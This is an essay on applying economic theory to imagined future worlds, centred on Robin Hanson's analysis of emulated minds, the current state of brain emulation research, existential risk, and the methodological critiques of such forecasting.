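# Economic reasoning about the far future, emulated minds and existential risk

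## Background: economic models, emulated minds and existential risk

Writers on the economics of the far future apply ordinary economic theory, such as textbook models of rents and wages, to worlds that no one has observed. They have asked what would happen to pay if computers could run copies of human minds, how colonists would behave on a frontier spreading between stars, and how much income a society should give up to lower its chance of extinction. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out the most detailed case, an economy of copied minds, in a book and in essays going back to 1994. Growth theorists and public policy researchers have arrived at related questions independently.

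### How an economic model works

An economic model is a simplified description of how people, firms and resources interact, used to work out consequences by logic or arithmetic. Suppose that in a town's strawberry market, shoppers want 1,000 − 100p boxes a day at a price of p pounds a box, and growers bring 150p. At £5, growers bring 750 boxes, shoppers take 500, and 250 rot. A grower with rotting fruit does better by cutting the price a little, so £5 cannot last. At £3, the stalls empty early, and any grower could charge more. The quantities match only at £4, when growers bring 600 boxes and shoppers buy them all. Economists call this an equilibrium, a state in which no one in the model can gain by changing what they do.

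If a frost cuts the growers' supply to 100p boxes, the same arithmetic gives a price of £5 and sales of 500 boxes. The frost is exogenous (it comes from outside the model) and the price is endogenous (the model determines it). Most economic reasoning about strange futures has this form, with a new technology in place of the frost. An economist can estimate the numbers 100 and 150 from a real town's past sales, but a world that has never existed has no sales records, so the direction of a change is often easier to defend than its size.

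Wages are set in the same way. Suppose a grower's first picker gathers 30 boxes a day, a second adds 25, a third 18 and a fourth 10. Each amount is a marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. With strawberries at £4 a box, the third picker adds £72 a day and the fourth £40. If pickers cost £60 a day, the grower hires three. If pickers became so plentiful that every grower could have a fourth, the fourth would find work only at £40 or less, and competition would lower the others' pay too.

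A machine that picks strawberries is a substitute for pickers because it can replace them. A refrigerated van is a complement to pickers because it lets the grower sell in more distant markets, which makes each picker's work more valuable. An invention can be both, replacing some workers while making the work of those who operate it more valuable. Whether wages fall or rise depends on which effect is larger.

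### Economics outside the market

None of this logic requires strawberries, or even money. From the 1950s onwards Gary Becker of the University of Chicago applied it to discrimination, crime and family life. In his 1968 article on crime, an offender with income Y (including the loot) faces a probability p of conviction and a punishment worth f in money. With U for the satisfaction that income brings, the crime is worth on average

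pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

and the offender compares this with what honest work would bring. Raising either p or f should reduce crime, but catching more people takes police and courts, while raising a fine costs the state very little. Becker later treated marriage as a kind of market and children as a choice between having more of them and spending more on each. Scholars of law and economics, Richard Posner among them, analysed legal rules as prices on behaviour: liability for accidents makes careless driving more expensive. In public choice, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock assumed that politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as shoppers and firms do. Economists had been using the phrase "economic imperialism" for such expansion since the 1930s, and George Stigler cheerfully called economics an imperial science in 1984. "Economics imperialism" is now the usual label, partly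 to keep it apart from the economics of actual empires.

Becker made the case for the expansion in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* (1976), where he defined economics by its method rather than its subject matter. The method assumes that people pursue their aims as well as they can, that markets of some kind bring their choices into balance, and that their basic preferences are stable. Analysts who assume stable preferences cannot explain every change in behaviour by a change in taste, and must look for a cost or opportunity that changed. Edward Lazear, in *Economic Imperialism* (2000), added that the approach produces claims that data can refute, and that economists' attention to efficiency leads them to questions other social sciences overlook. He also cited the discipline's popularity with students and policymakers, which is weaker evidence because a popular approach can still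 be wrong.

Ronald Coase, a founder of law and economics, doubted that economists would keep their advantage in other disciplines. In *Economics and Contiguous Disciplines* (1978) he argued that a shared subject matter holds a discipline together over the long run. Economists owed much of their precision to measuring things in money, which they often could not do outside markets. Once lawyers and political scientists had learned the few useful truths of economics, economists in those fields would face rivals who knew the subject better. The philosopher Uskali Mäki accepted in 2009 that explaining many things with one theory is a legitimate aim, but set conditions. He thought that deriving crime and marriage from the same equations achieves little unless the same causes really operate in both, and that economists working far outside their usual subject should be especially ready to be wrong.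 Economists who study the far future don't face the rivals Coase described, because no specialist knows the facts of a society that does not exist. This also means that no such specialist can correct their mistakes.

### Early applications to imagined worlds

Some of the first economic analyses of worlds no one had observed were jokes with real content. In 1978 Paul Krugman, then a young trade economist, wrote a paper on trade between planets orbiting different stars. In the version eventually published in a journal, *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, Krugman (2010) called it a "serious analysis of a ridiculous subject".

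The puzzle is about interest. A merchant on the planet Trantor spends k on fitting out a ship and G on a cargo, exchanges the cargo on Earth, and returns with Earth goods that sell for R. Each leg takes N years by the planets' clocks. Moving clocks run slow, however, so a ship travelling at speed v records only 2N√(1 − v²/c²) years for the round trip, where c is the speed of light. Money tied up in cargo costs interest for as long as the trip lasts, and the two clocks disagree about how long that is. Krugman settled the matter by opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. The merchant could have bought a bond on Trantor, and the bond would have grown by Trantor's clock whatever happened aboard the ship. With r as the interest rate, the voyage therefore pays only if

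R ≥ (k + G)(1 + r)²ᴺ

At 80% of light speed, a trip that takes 20 years as measured on the planets takes 12 years on board. At 3% interest, the merchant needs a return of about 81% on the outlay if interest is counted over the 20 planetary years, compared with 43% if it is counted over the 12 years on board. The planetary figure is the correct one.

Krugman's second theorem is that interest rates on the two planets will be equal if beings may hold assets on both. This is less obvious than it is for London and New York, because investors cannot move money quickly between stars. But a Trantorian can ship goods to Earth, hold Earth bonds for some years, and then ship goods home. Competition among merchants already makes the price differences between the planets cover the interest for the years of travel. If Earth bonds paid more, this sequence would therefore earn more than investing on Trantor,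 and investors would repeat it until the advantage disappeared. Both proofs assume that investors forecast prices perfectly over indefinite periods, an assumption Krugman uses to make fun of economists. Even so, the usual reasoning about bonds still applies between planets, and relativity changes only how time is measured.

In *Is Time Travel Impossible? A Financial Proof* (1986), the finance professor Marc Reinganum reasoned from economic data to physics. If time machines ever existed, a traveller could carry money into the past, deposit it at interest, and return to collect a fortune without waiting. Travellers would keep doing this until the interest rate fell to zero. Since interest rates are positive, Reinganum concluded that time machines do not exist and never will, because visitors from any future century could use our banks. The argument works only if travellers can reach our period,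 carry acceptable money, and trade on a scale that moves the market. The converse does not follow, so interest rates at or below zero in Japan, Switzerland and the euro area during the 2010s were not evidence of time travel.

By the late 1990s, Hanson was complaining of a gap between two groups. Engineers and writers of realistic science fiction carefully worked out the physics of starships or tiny machines, then added economic assumptions that he found laughable. Professional economists knew better, but when they looked more than a few years ahead, they left out specific technologies and wrote about broad processes that continued much as before. Hanson proposed to fill the gap with what he called the economics of science fiction, or of future technology. *The economics of brain emulations* (Hanson, 2009) argues that technologists who rely on "amateur intuitions about the social world" have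 trouble telling which technologies will matter most. His complaint about economists is somewhat weaker now, because growth theorists model advanced automation directly. His proposal also assumes that economic theory still holds in such unfamiliar conditions, which Hanson defends and many of his critics deny.

### Whole brain emulation and its present state

The technology Hanson has focused on most is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain detailed enough to behave as that person would. He calls such an emulation an "em". Making one requires a scan fine enough to record the brain's cells and connections, models of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and computers cheap enough to run the result. In his economic argument, Hanson supposes that all this has happened and asks what would follow.

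In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "emulation" for models that reproduce the causes inside the brain as well as the resulting behaviour. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which may copy the diarist's style convincingly but would most likely invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation would contain the memory, or report that it was absent.

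Scanning has advanced furthest. Researchers preserve a dead brain, image it in extremely thin layers, and trace every cell through the images to produce a complete wiring diagram, called a connectome. In September 2026 an international team published one for the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It covers 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, and seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026), an announcement from UKRI, Britain's public research funder. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the fly map covers. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest human sample at comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, and people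 have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

Mapping a brain is expensive, but the cost is falling quickly. The same report puts the price of a reconstructed neuron at $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by the report's project lead, projects that new methods of enlarging, colouring and automatically tracing tissue could make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That is about $1.40 a neuron, or around $120 billion for a human brain at the same rate. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

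The cell models look like the harder problem. A wiring diagram gives the number of contacts between two neurons but not how strong each contact is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how it changes with learning. Recordings from living brains could in principle supply the missing values, but the best coverage is about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's nervous system, at speeds usually too slow to catch individual signals, so modellers guess. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a well-known fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, gave every neuron identical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of contacts by one constant.

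When the researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in this crude model, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, which flies extend when they touch sugar. They then tested the model's predictions in living flies, using light to activate the corresponding cells. Some predictions held and others failed, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. These results are evidence that wiring alone carries a good deal of information about function, at least for simple reflexes in an animal whose wiring varies little between individuals.

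An uploaded fly is still a long way off, although the startup Eon Systems claimed one in March 2026. Eon showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed and fed, and announced plans to emulate a mouse within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model was based on Shiu's published work, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. About two weeks later, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported, other researchers made a network based on a worm's wiring drive the same kind of virtual fly. They placed a trainable layer between the worm network and the fly's legs and, according to a review of *The digital sphinx*, adjusted that layer by trial and error until the body walked. Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence that the brain model is right, because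 a trained link can produce it even from the wiring of an animal with no legs.

Some of the critics want emulation to succeed. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes the technology, titled its response *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation had privately advised Eon against the claim. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hanson is also an adviser to the company and that he reposted Hayworth's complaint.

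Computing is probably the smallest of the three obstacles. A web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, estimates that a human-scale model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) and about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second. Memory and the speed of links between chips are tighter limits than arithmetic speed. These estimates assume fairly simple neurons. Nobody yet knows whether faithful emulation requires more of the brain's chemistry, which would raise them.

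The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes such a simulation as "likely a few decades away", and the Asimov Press essay gives the same estimate. Both estimates come from people close to the 2025 report, whose co-author Shiu holds equity in Eon. They seem reasonable as guesses, but the gap between simulating a fly's reflexes and emulating a person who can hold a job is too large for anyone to extrapolate with much confidence.

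### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into general use in 2002. The loss must be permanent, so a plague that killed a third of the world's population would not count if civilisation recovered. A worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow might count even if it killed nobody. Loss of potential is harder to judge than extinction because people disagree about what the future could otherwise have held.

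Economists usually represent such a risk by a hazard rate, the probability per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year leaves a 90% chance of surviving the next century but only a 37% chance of surviving the next thousand years.

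## Why economic theory might hold in unfamiliar worlds

Economists who estimate a wage for a copied mind rely on a prior claim, that theory developed in ordinary markets still applies where the markets, the workers and perhaps the minds are different. Hanson's defence of that claim, in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book on emulations, and in shorter pieces, comes to roughly this:

1. Agents in an unfamiliar world will still want more than they can have, and will still compete for it.
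2. Economists have already applied the same theory, with fair success, to societies very different from their own.
3. People who forecast without the theory fall back on untrained intuition about society.
4. Standard theory therefore gives the best first estimate of what such a world would be like.

The conclusion is weaker than it may look, because the best available estimate can still be a poor one.

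### Scarcity, competition and force

The argument's safest assumption is that some resources will still be scarce. A society that could copy workers would have plenty of labour, but every copy would need hardware, power and cooling, so those would be scarce instead.

Competition is nearly as safe a basis for prediction. In Wright's podcast episode *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, Hanson called it one of the most robust guides to strange worlds. Organisms competed for billions of years before any of them could form a plan, so predictions from competition don't require clever agents. Decision theory, the study of how to act on uncertain beliefs, allows further predictions about agents that can sense, remember and choose. Game theory also applies if those agents can anticipate one another. In the same interview, Hanson conceded that the range of possible minds is enormous and that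 someone living a thousand years ago would have had great trouble foreseeing the Industrial Revolution.

But neither scarcity nor competition implies a market. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein modelled a society in which the strong take things from the weak. The strongest agent seizes the goods he likes best, up to the limit of what he can use, the next strongest chooses from what is left, and so on. Nobody can then gain by seizing more, so this is an equilibrium. It is also efficient in the economist's sense, since no rearrangement would help one agent without hurting another.

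The political scientist Paul Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* thought Hanson was far too optimistic about war. The book's longest discussion of war is two and a half pages. Musgrave expected emulations who care about status, clan and property to have plenty to fight over. He also expected the threat of war to produce central authorities with coercive powers, which Hanson's fairly stateless society lacks.

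Hanson (2008), in *Wrapping Up*, expected large-scale cooperation because people dislike risk, fighting over resources destroys them, and institutions such as property rights enforce bargains that benefit both sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who was debating him, answered that humans also keep agreements because they have a sense of honour and absorb the morality of their group. If Yudkowsky is right, market theory works partly because of a human trait that most economic models leave out. Emulations would start with that trait because they are copies of people, but other kinds of mind might not. The textbook results about wages and rents therefore depend on the extra assumptions of secure property and voluntary trade.

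### Evidence from other societies

In *Social Science Critics*, Hanson repeats the central argument of his book. He argues that economic theories apply reasonably well to other classes, to very different nations and to people who lived thousands of years ago, even though the agents in formal models are quite alien. Those agents are selfish and perfectly rational, and they cannot forget anything or make a mistake. If theory built on such agents works for humans, he reasons, it can plausibly work for emulations.

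There is some historical evidence that economic theory holds in unfamiliar settings. R. A. Radford, a British officer captured in the Second World War, described in 1945 how prisoners traded the contents of their Red Cross parcels, using cigarettes as money. When a new batch of cigarettes arrived, prices in cigarettes rose, as an economist would expect when the money supply increases. However, the prisoners had grown up in market economies and brought their habits with them.

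Medieval England is a harder test. The Black Death killed perhaps 40% of the population in 1348 and 1349. The survivors had more land each, so a worker's marginal product rose. The government tried to hold pay at its old level by law, yet real wages roughly doubled over the next century. Labour was also scarce in much of eastern Europe, but landlords there bound peasants to the land between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour was the motive for serfdom, since a landowner who had to bid for workers would have earned little from the land. Economists can explain what a worker's labour was worth in both places, but they need political history to explain who received that value.

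The point about alien agents is also right, at least for some results. Becker showed in 1962 that shoppers who choose at random still buy less of a good when its price rises. Suppose a shopper has £12 and is equally likely to buy any number of boxes of strawberries they can afford. They buy 1.5 boxes on average at £4 a box but only one at £6, because they can no longer afford three. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran auctions among computer programs that bid at random, with the single rule that they never trade at a loss. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade.

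These experiments are a partial answer to two critics Hanson quotes. Jonathan Cowie, a reviewer with a background in biology, doubted that findings about living creatures could transfer to machine code. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow thought the emulations in the book were more rational than people. Neither biology nor rationality seems to matter much for simple results about prices.

Other results depend heavily on who the agents are. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second accepts or refuses. If the second refuses, neither gets anything. The textbook prediction is that a selfish responder would accept any offer, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies around 2000, average offers exceeded this prediction in every society, ranging from 26% among the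 Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

In 1991, Alvin Roth and colleagues compared bargaining with market competition in experiments in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. When two people bargained over a sum, behaviour varied between the cities and stayed far from the equilibrium predicted for selfish players. But when several buyers, usually nine, competed for one item from a single seller, prices in all four cities soon reached the predicted level, with nearly all the gain going to the seller. Intense competition apparently leaves culture and fairness little room to affect the price, though the experiments covered only industrial societies.

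Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan raised a related general objection in *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010). They reported that 96% of the subjects in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population, and that these subjects are often unusual by global standards. The objection is serious for claims about how emulations would bargain, bond or bring up children, but much less serious for claims about pay in a crowded labour market.

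Failed replications also weaken individual findings more than they weaken theory. In 2015 a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies and obtained a statistically significant result in 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals. A year later, a team led by Colin Camerer repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics and confirmed 11. Wage theory survives such failures fairly easily because it doesn't rest on any single experiment. However, *The Age of Em* also draws on many individual findings from psychology and sociology. Rafal Smigrodzki, another critic whom Hanson quotes, singled out a passage that used the earnings of lesbian women, and found such chapters exhausting to believe. Hanson replies to his critics that most social science theory is not very sensitive to details of biology or brain design, which is a fair defence of the theory but doesn't cover the individual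 findings.

### Judging a model without its world

The usual defence of unrealistic assumptions comes from Milton Friedman's essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Friedman held that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the things they use it to predict, whether or not its assumptions are true. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof, even though the ball falls through air, but it fails badly for a feather. People who use the formula have to know the conditions in which it works, and they learn those by trying it.

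Friedman's argument answers the complaint that textbook agents are unrealistic, but it doesn't justify trusting the theory somewhere new. Nobody knows whether the theory's simplifications would matter as little in an emulation economy as ignoring air resistance does for a falling ball, or as much as it does for a feather. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made a related objection in 1992, arguing that someone buying a used car would be foolish to rely on a short road test without also looking under the bonnet. The test covers only a few roads, and the state of the engine is evidence about how the car will run on the others. Critics can't test predictions about a world that doesn't exist yet, so they mostly have to inspect the assumptions.

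Robert Sugden offered a different account in *Credible Worlds* (2000). His main example was a model in which Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a grid and moved any coin with too few neighbours of its own kind. Even when the rule required only about a third of a coin's neighbours to match, the board ended up sharply segregated. Sugden treats Schelling's board as one more city. If mild preferences for similar neighbours produce segregation there and in other invented cities, an economist can infer that they may do so in a real one, much as someone might reason from Detroit to Cleveland. The strength of the inference depends on whether the invented city could be real, given what we know about how the world works. Sugden compares this credibility to that of a realistic novel.

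His account fits far-future economics rather well, but it exposes a difficulty in judging the models. Schelling's readers could visit Cleveland to compare it with the board, whereas readers of *The Age of Em* have to compare a model with another imagined world, guided only by their sense of what is plausible. That sense comes from experience of human societies, so some of the intuition that Hanson wants to replace with theory returns when readers decide which theoretical world to believe.

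Economists can at least test how much a result depends on details by changing an assumption and deriving the result again. Philosophers call this robustness analysis. In the strawberry market, a frost raised the price from £4 to £5, assuming that shoppers want 1,000 − 100p boxes. If they instead spend £2,400 a day on strawberries whatever the price, the market still balances at £4 before the frost and at about £4.90 afterwards, so the price rise is robust to the change. It is not robust to a legal price ceiling of £4. With the ceiling, growers bring 400 boxes after the frost while shoppers of either kind want 600, and who gets them depends on queues or favours. The frost still makes strawberries scarce, but it no longer raises their price.

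Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni argued in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010) that much theoretical work in economics consists of such checks. They separated the assumptions that describe the supposed cause from those a modeller adds to make the mathematics manageable. Krugman's model of why industry clusters in one region, for instance, used a convenient formula for tastes and represented transport costs as a fraction of the cargo lost in transit. Other economists replaced these simplifications and still got clustering, which gave them more reason to attribute the result to the supposed cause. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected in 2011 that the alternative models usually share their central assumptions, so agreement among them is weak evidence that those assumptions are true. This objection seems right, and it matters more for distant worlds.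 Economists have varied the shape of demand curves many times, but until recently almost none of them varied the assumption that making a new worker takes about twenty years.

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, ran an informal robustness check on *The Age of Em*. Caplan thinks people would copy docile minds and use them as slaves, and Hanson had claimed that most of his predictions would hold even if Caplan were right. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan drew five pages at random and checked each forecast. In the Econlib version of the test, he rejected the idea that huge cities would lead nations to merge, expecting free-trade zones at most. He let stand the prediction that larger cities could allow more social complexity, but called it very vague. Five pages marked by an opponent prove little, but they illustrate how forecasts that survive a change of assumptions tend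 to be less specific.

### When people adapt to the rules

Robert Lucas identified a more specific danger in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). A regularity that economists have measured under one set of rules may disappear when the rules change, because people adapt. The trade-off between unemployment and inflation is an example. In the United States, unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969 while inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%, and many economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. But by 1975, unemployment was 8.5% and inflation about 9%.

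The earlier pattern depended on inflation surprising workers. When prices rise faster than workers expect, wage offers look more generous than they are, and more people accept jobs. Once workers expect the inflation, they ask for higher pay to match, and the extra employment disappears. A statistician could therefore have measured the 1960s trade-off between inflation and unemployment perfectly and still made wrong predictions about the 1970s.

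Theory did better than measurement in this episode. Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Friedman in 1968 reasoned, before it happened, that the trade-off would vanish once people came to expect inflation. Their success supports Hanson's claim in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that economists often have insightful things to say about unprecedented situations, though he granted that economics is less accurate and less testable than physics. Economists also get such situations wrong. In 1943 Paul Samuelson, reasoning from the best Keynesian theory of the day, warned that a sudden end to the war could bring record unemployment. Millions of American soldiers then came home, and unemployment stayed around 4%.

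Lucas's remedy was to build models from people's aims and from what technology allows, since a change of policy should change neither. That remedy is only partly available here, because writers on emulation assume different technology, and selection among copies might change the aims as well. Some economic reasoning avoids this problem. Spending cannot exceed income plus borrowing in any society. Krugman's argument about bonds on Trantor requires little more than traders who prefer more money to less. The claim that an extra picker adds less than the one before depends on land and plants more than on psychology. Measured quantities are still vulnerable to it, including how sharply shoppers respond to prices, how much households save and how fast economies have grown. Even the direction of an effect carries over only if the institutions that produce it do too.

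### The alternative to theory

Hanson's third step concerns the alternatives to economic theory, chiefly the social intuitions of engineers, which he criticizes in *The Economics of Science Fiction*. He told The Jim Rutt Show that technologists have often assured him that one can envision future technologies but not their social consequences. He once held a similar attitude. In *Social Scientists Know Lots*, he recalls learning as a physics student that "social science" was a contradiction in terms, a view he gave up after training in experimental economics. He thinks outsiders miss how much experts know because experts who speak in public tend to say what their audiences want to hear. A reader remarked below the essay that no commenter had given an example of something social scientists know. Examples exist, including the auctions described above, but leaving them out is awkward in an essay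 with that title.

The evidence on expert forecasting only partly supports Hanson's case. Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 political and economic predictions from 284 experts over roughly two decades, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts clearly beat undergraduates who had read short briefings, so knowledge helped. But they did no better inside their specialities than outside them, and they did worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated recent trends. Most of the predictions were for only a few years ahead.

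Economic theory has alternatives besides untrained intuition. Musgrave, a political scientist, would start from war and the state. A historian might start from earlier societies that treated people as property. Forecasters can also give wide ranges or decline to forecast.

Hanson's better argument is about using tested abstractions. A summary by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*, gives his 2008 advice as avoiding abstractions invented only for distant things and using ones that have proved their worth on nearby things. *Vet Abstractions* adds that academics challenge and refine each other's concepts, while educated people elsewhere trust theirs too readily. Yudkowsky replied to the 2008 advice that past data usually fit several abstractions equally well, and that these can diverge when extended to new cases. Both points are right, and together they suggest considering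 several well-tested theories.

The testing is also looser than in physics. Spescha (2026), in *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences*, traces differences in precision to auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions about instruments, data and other theories that any test requires. Where these assumptions vary widely between studies, so do the results, and a researcher can often blame a failed prediction on one of the assumptions. In *The Crisis of Zombie Social Science*, the political scientist Brian Klaas calls social science theories almost impossible to refute. Blau replies in *Social Science and Its Critics* that many critics attack a caricature, for instance by focusing on the search for laws or predictions when these often no longer matter. That may well answer the critics, but Hanson can't use this defense because he wants to make predictions.

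Caplan objects that standard theory doesn't even yield a first estimate. He wrote on Econlib that everything depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory covers this. Hanson's method can accommodate the objection. He told Scientific American, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that analysts could define many scenarios, apply standard theory to each, and let betting markets estimate which technologies will arrive when. A first estimate would then be conditional, such as how wages would change if certain people were copied under certain laws. Theory does seem the best starting point for conditional estimates of prices, pay and rents. It is less clearly the best starting point for family life, religion or war.

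### Weather and climate

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, enjoyed *The Age of Em* but doubted, in a review for Washington Monthly, that social science can support such specific forecasts. He drew loosely on Karl Popper, who argued that history depends on the growth of knowledge and that nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. From the anthropologist and philosopher Ernest Gellner he took the more modest aim of identifying the forces that shape the range of possible societies, without predicting which society will come about. He also questioned whether competition leads to efficient practices as quickly as Hanson supposes. Farrell thought the book serves much the same purpose as good science fiction. He compared it with the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi, where those who control copied minds can reshape and break them, in vast hierarchies of exploitation.

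In *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, Hanson replied by comparing social forecasting to climate forecasting. Forecasters cannot predict a given day's weather more than a few weeks ahead, but they can predict how carbon emissions will shift the climate, the overall distribution of weather, far into the future. Hanson took Farrell to be denying that anyone can predict the social equivalent of climate. If so, he asked, why study a range of possible societies at all? Farrell's own suspicion that the future will look more like Rajaniemi's hierarchies is a broad claim of the kind he thought impossible to make. Hanson also conceded that his uncertainty is spread widely around the single scenario he describes, and guessed that Farrell had thought him more confident than he was.

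Hanson is right on the logical point, since nobody can rank Rajaniemi's future above his without some view about what is likely. Part of Popper's argument also doesn't apply to Hanson, because he assumes the new technology instead of predicting its discovery. The argument still applies to whatever the emulations invent.

The analogy with climate science makes economic forecasts look better supported than they are, though. Climate scientists know the physics of carbon dioxide from laboratory measurements, and they can test their models against more than a century of records and traces of much older climates. Economists have only one human history, with no record of a change like this one. The analogy also fits some outcomes better than others. A wage reflects millions of separate decisions, so individual oddities tend to cancel out. Whether emulations are citizens or property might depend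 on one war or a few court rulings, which makes it harder to predict, like weather. Farrell found Hanson inconsistent on this matter, and Hanson replied that much of the book doesn't depend on the answer. That may be true of rents and the density of cities, but who keeps the income does depend on it, as the contrast between English wages and eastern European serfdom suggests.

### Predictions and politics

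Nikola Danaylov, who hosts a podcast about the future of technology, objected to the whole exercise on political grounds after interviewing Hanson about a draft of the book. In *Robin Hanson (part 2)*, Danaylov (2013) listed what shocked him: collective punishment, fully private law and policing, minds running a thousand times faster than others with a thousand times the votes, and the deletion of emulations who can't pay for storage. He compared this deletion to shooting tenants who miss their rent. He called these suggestions "extremist politics in disguise" and argued that no social science could ever justify positions on such deeply ethical and political questions.

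In *Is Social Science Extremist?*, Hanson took this as an attack on prediction itself. As he reconstructed it, the argument was that social outcomes depend on billions of individual choices, ethics bears on those choices, and people are free to let it guide them, so nobody can forecast the outcomes better than chance. He doubted that Danaylov had made the same objection to forecasts in his roughly ninety other interviews. He thought the real complaint was that his own forecasts described a more unequal world than Danaylov wanted. Hanson offered them as predictions, and predicting an outcome does not mean endorsing it.

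Hanson is right about that distinction. Someone can forecast next year's evictions without favouring any of them. Freedom of choice doesn't make such numbers random either, since insurers and charities successfully predict the total of many morally serious decisions every year. According to *Finale*, the closing chapter of *The Age of Em*, readers of Hanson's drafts also raised the free-will objection. Others told him that nobody can predict the behaviour of creatures cleverer than themselves. He rejected this too, and he has a good case when it comes to markets. Cleverer traders notice sooner when the same good sells at two prices, so the gap should close faster.

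Danaylov, however, accuses Hanson of presenting political choices as findings, and his post contains no argument from free will. The accusation has some merit. A modeller has to decide what to treat as exogenous. If he assumes that creditors may delete debtors, his results will include a great deal of deletion, but that partly reflects the political choice he assumed. Publishing the forecast may also affect the outcome. Danaylov opens with Keynes's remark that the ideas of economists rule the world more than people realise, and legislators who believed a harsh outcome was inevitable might not try to forbid it.

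Economists can meet this objection by varying the laws they assume as well as the demand curves. Suppose a state forbids the deletion of any emulation. Storage still costs money, so the owner, the taxpayer or the emulation itself must pay for it indefinitely. If the law requires whoever makes a copy to pay, people will make fewer copies, and those copies will earn somewhat more. This prediction uses the same theory as Hanson's but assumes a law that Danaylov would presumably prefer.

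## Building a forecast from one changed assumption

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson changes one assumption about the world, supposing that emulations have become cheap, and leaves other things near their present state unless he sees a reason to change them. He then applies the standard results of one academic field after another to work out what would follow. When several values of some quantity seem possible, he picks either the most likely one or a simple one that makes the next step easier to analyse. For instance, he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

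In the Los Angeles Review of Books' *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson compared this approach to the work of historians, who start from a few documents and fossils and use theory to fill in the rest. A forecaster has fewer details to start from, so Hanson anchors his forecast on its defining assumptions. Historians also have the advantage that newly discovered documents may show where they are wrong.

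Hanson's forecast for cities combines several fields. Urban economists find that firms and workers gain from being close together, but that congestion limits how many can crowd in. Emulations could meet in virtual reality without moving their hardware, so congestion would fall and cities should grow. Packed hardware gives off heat, and he estimates that cooling pipes would fill roughly half of a city's volume. He predicts a few huge, hot cities and uses them as the setting for his chapters on politics and war.

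In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Baum (2017) found some of these extrapolations strained. Hanson's evidence that crowding would still be worthwhile included a popular article about the size of Amazon's data centres. In *Baum on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that economists understand the forces behind cities in some detail, and that most of the forces pulling activity together would remain. He is probably right that activity would still cluster, but at least one of those forces would weaken. Firms locate in cities partly to find workers with unusual skills, and a firm that can order a copy of the right worker has less need to be near many such workers.

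Hanson expects institutions to change substantially. He thinks emulations will make wide use of prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts, and he has promoted such markets for decades. Baum suspected that Hanson had built his hopes for today's society into the scenario. Hanson replied that futurists routinely imagine better machines but assume institutions won't improve, and that a more competitive world should adopt better versions of both. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Slate Star Codex, thought this a dangerous way to forecast. In 1900 the engineer John Watkins used similar reasoning to predict that English would drop the letters C, X and Q as inefficient. When analysts can choose between assuming that things stay much as they are and assuming that people adopt whatever works best, their personal preferences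 can easily shape the forecast.

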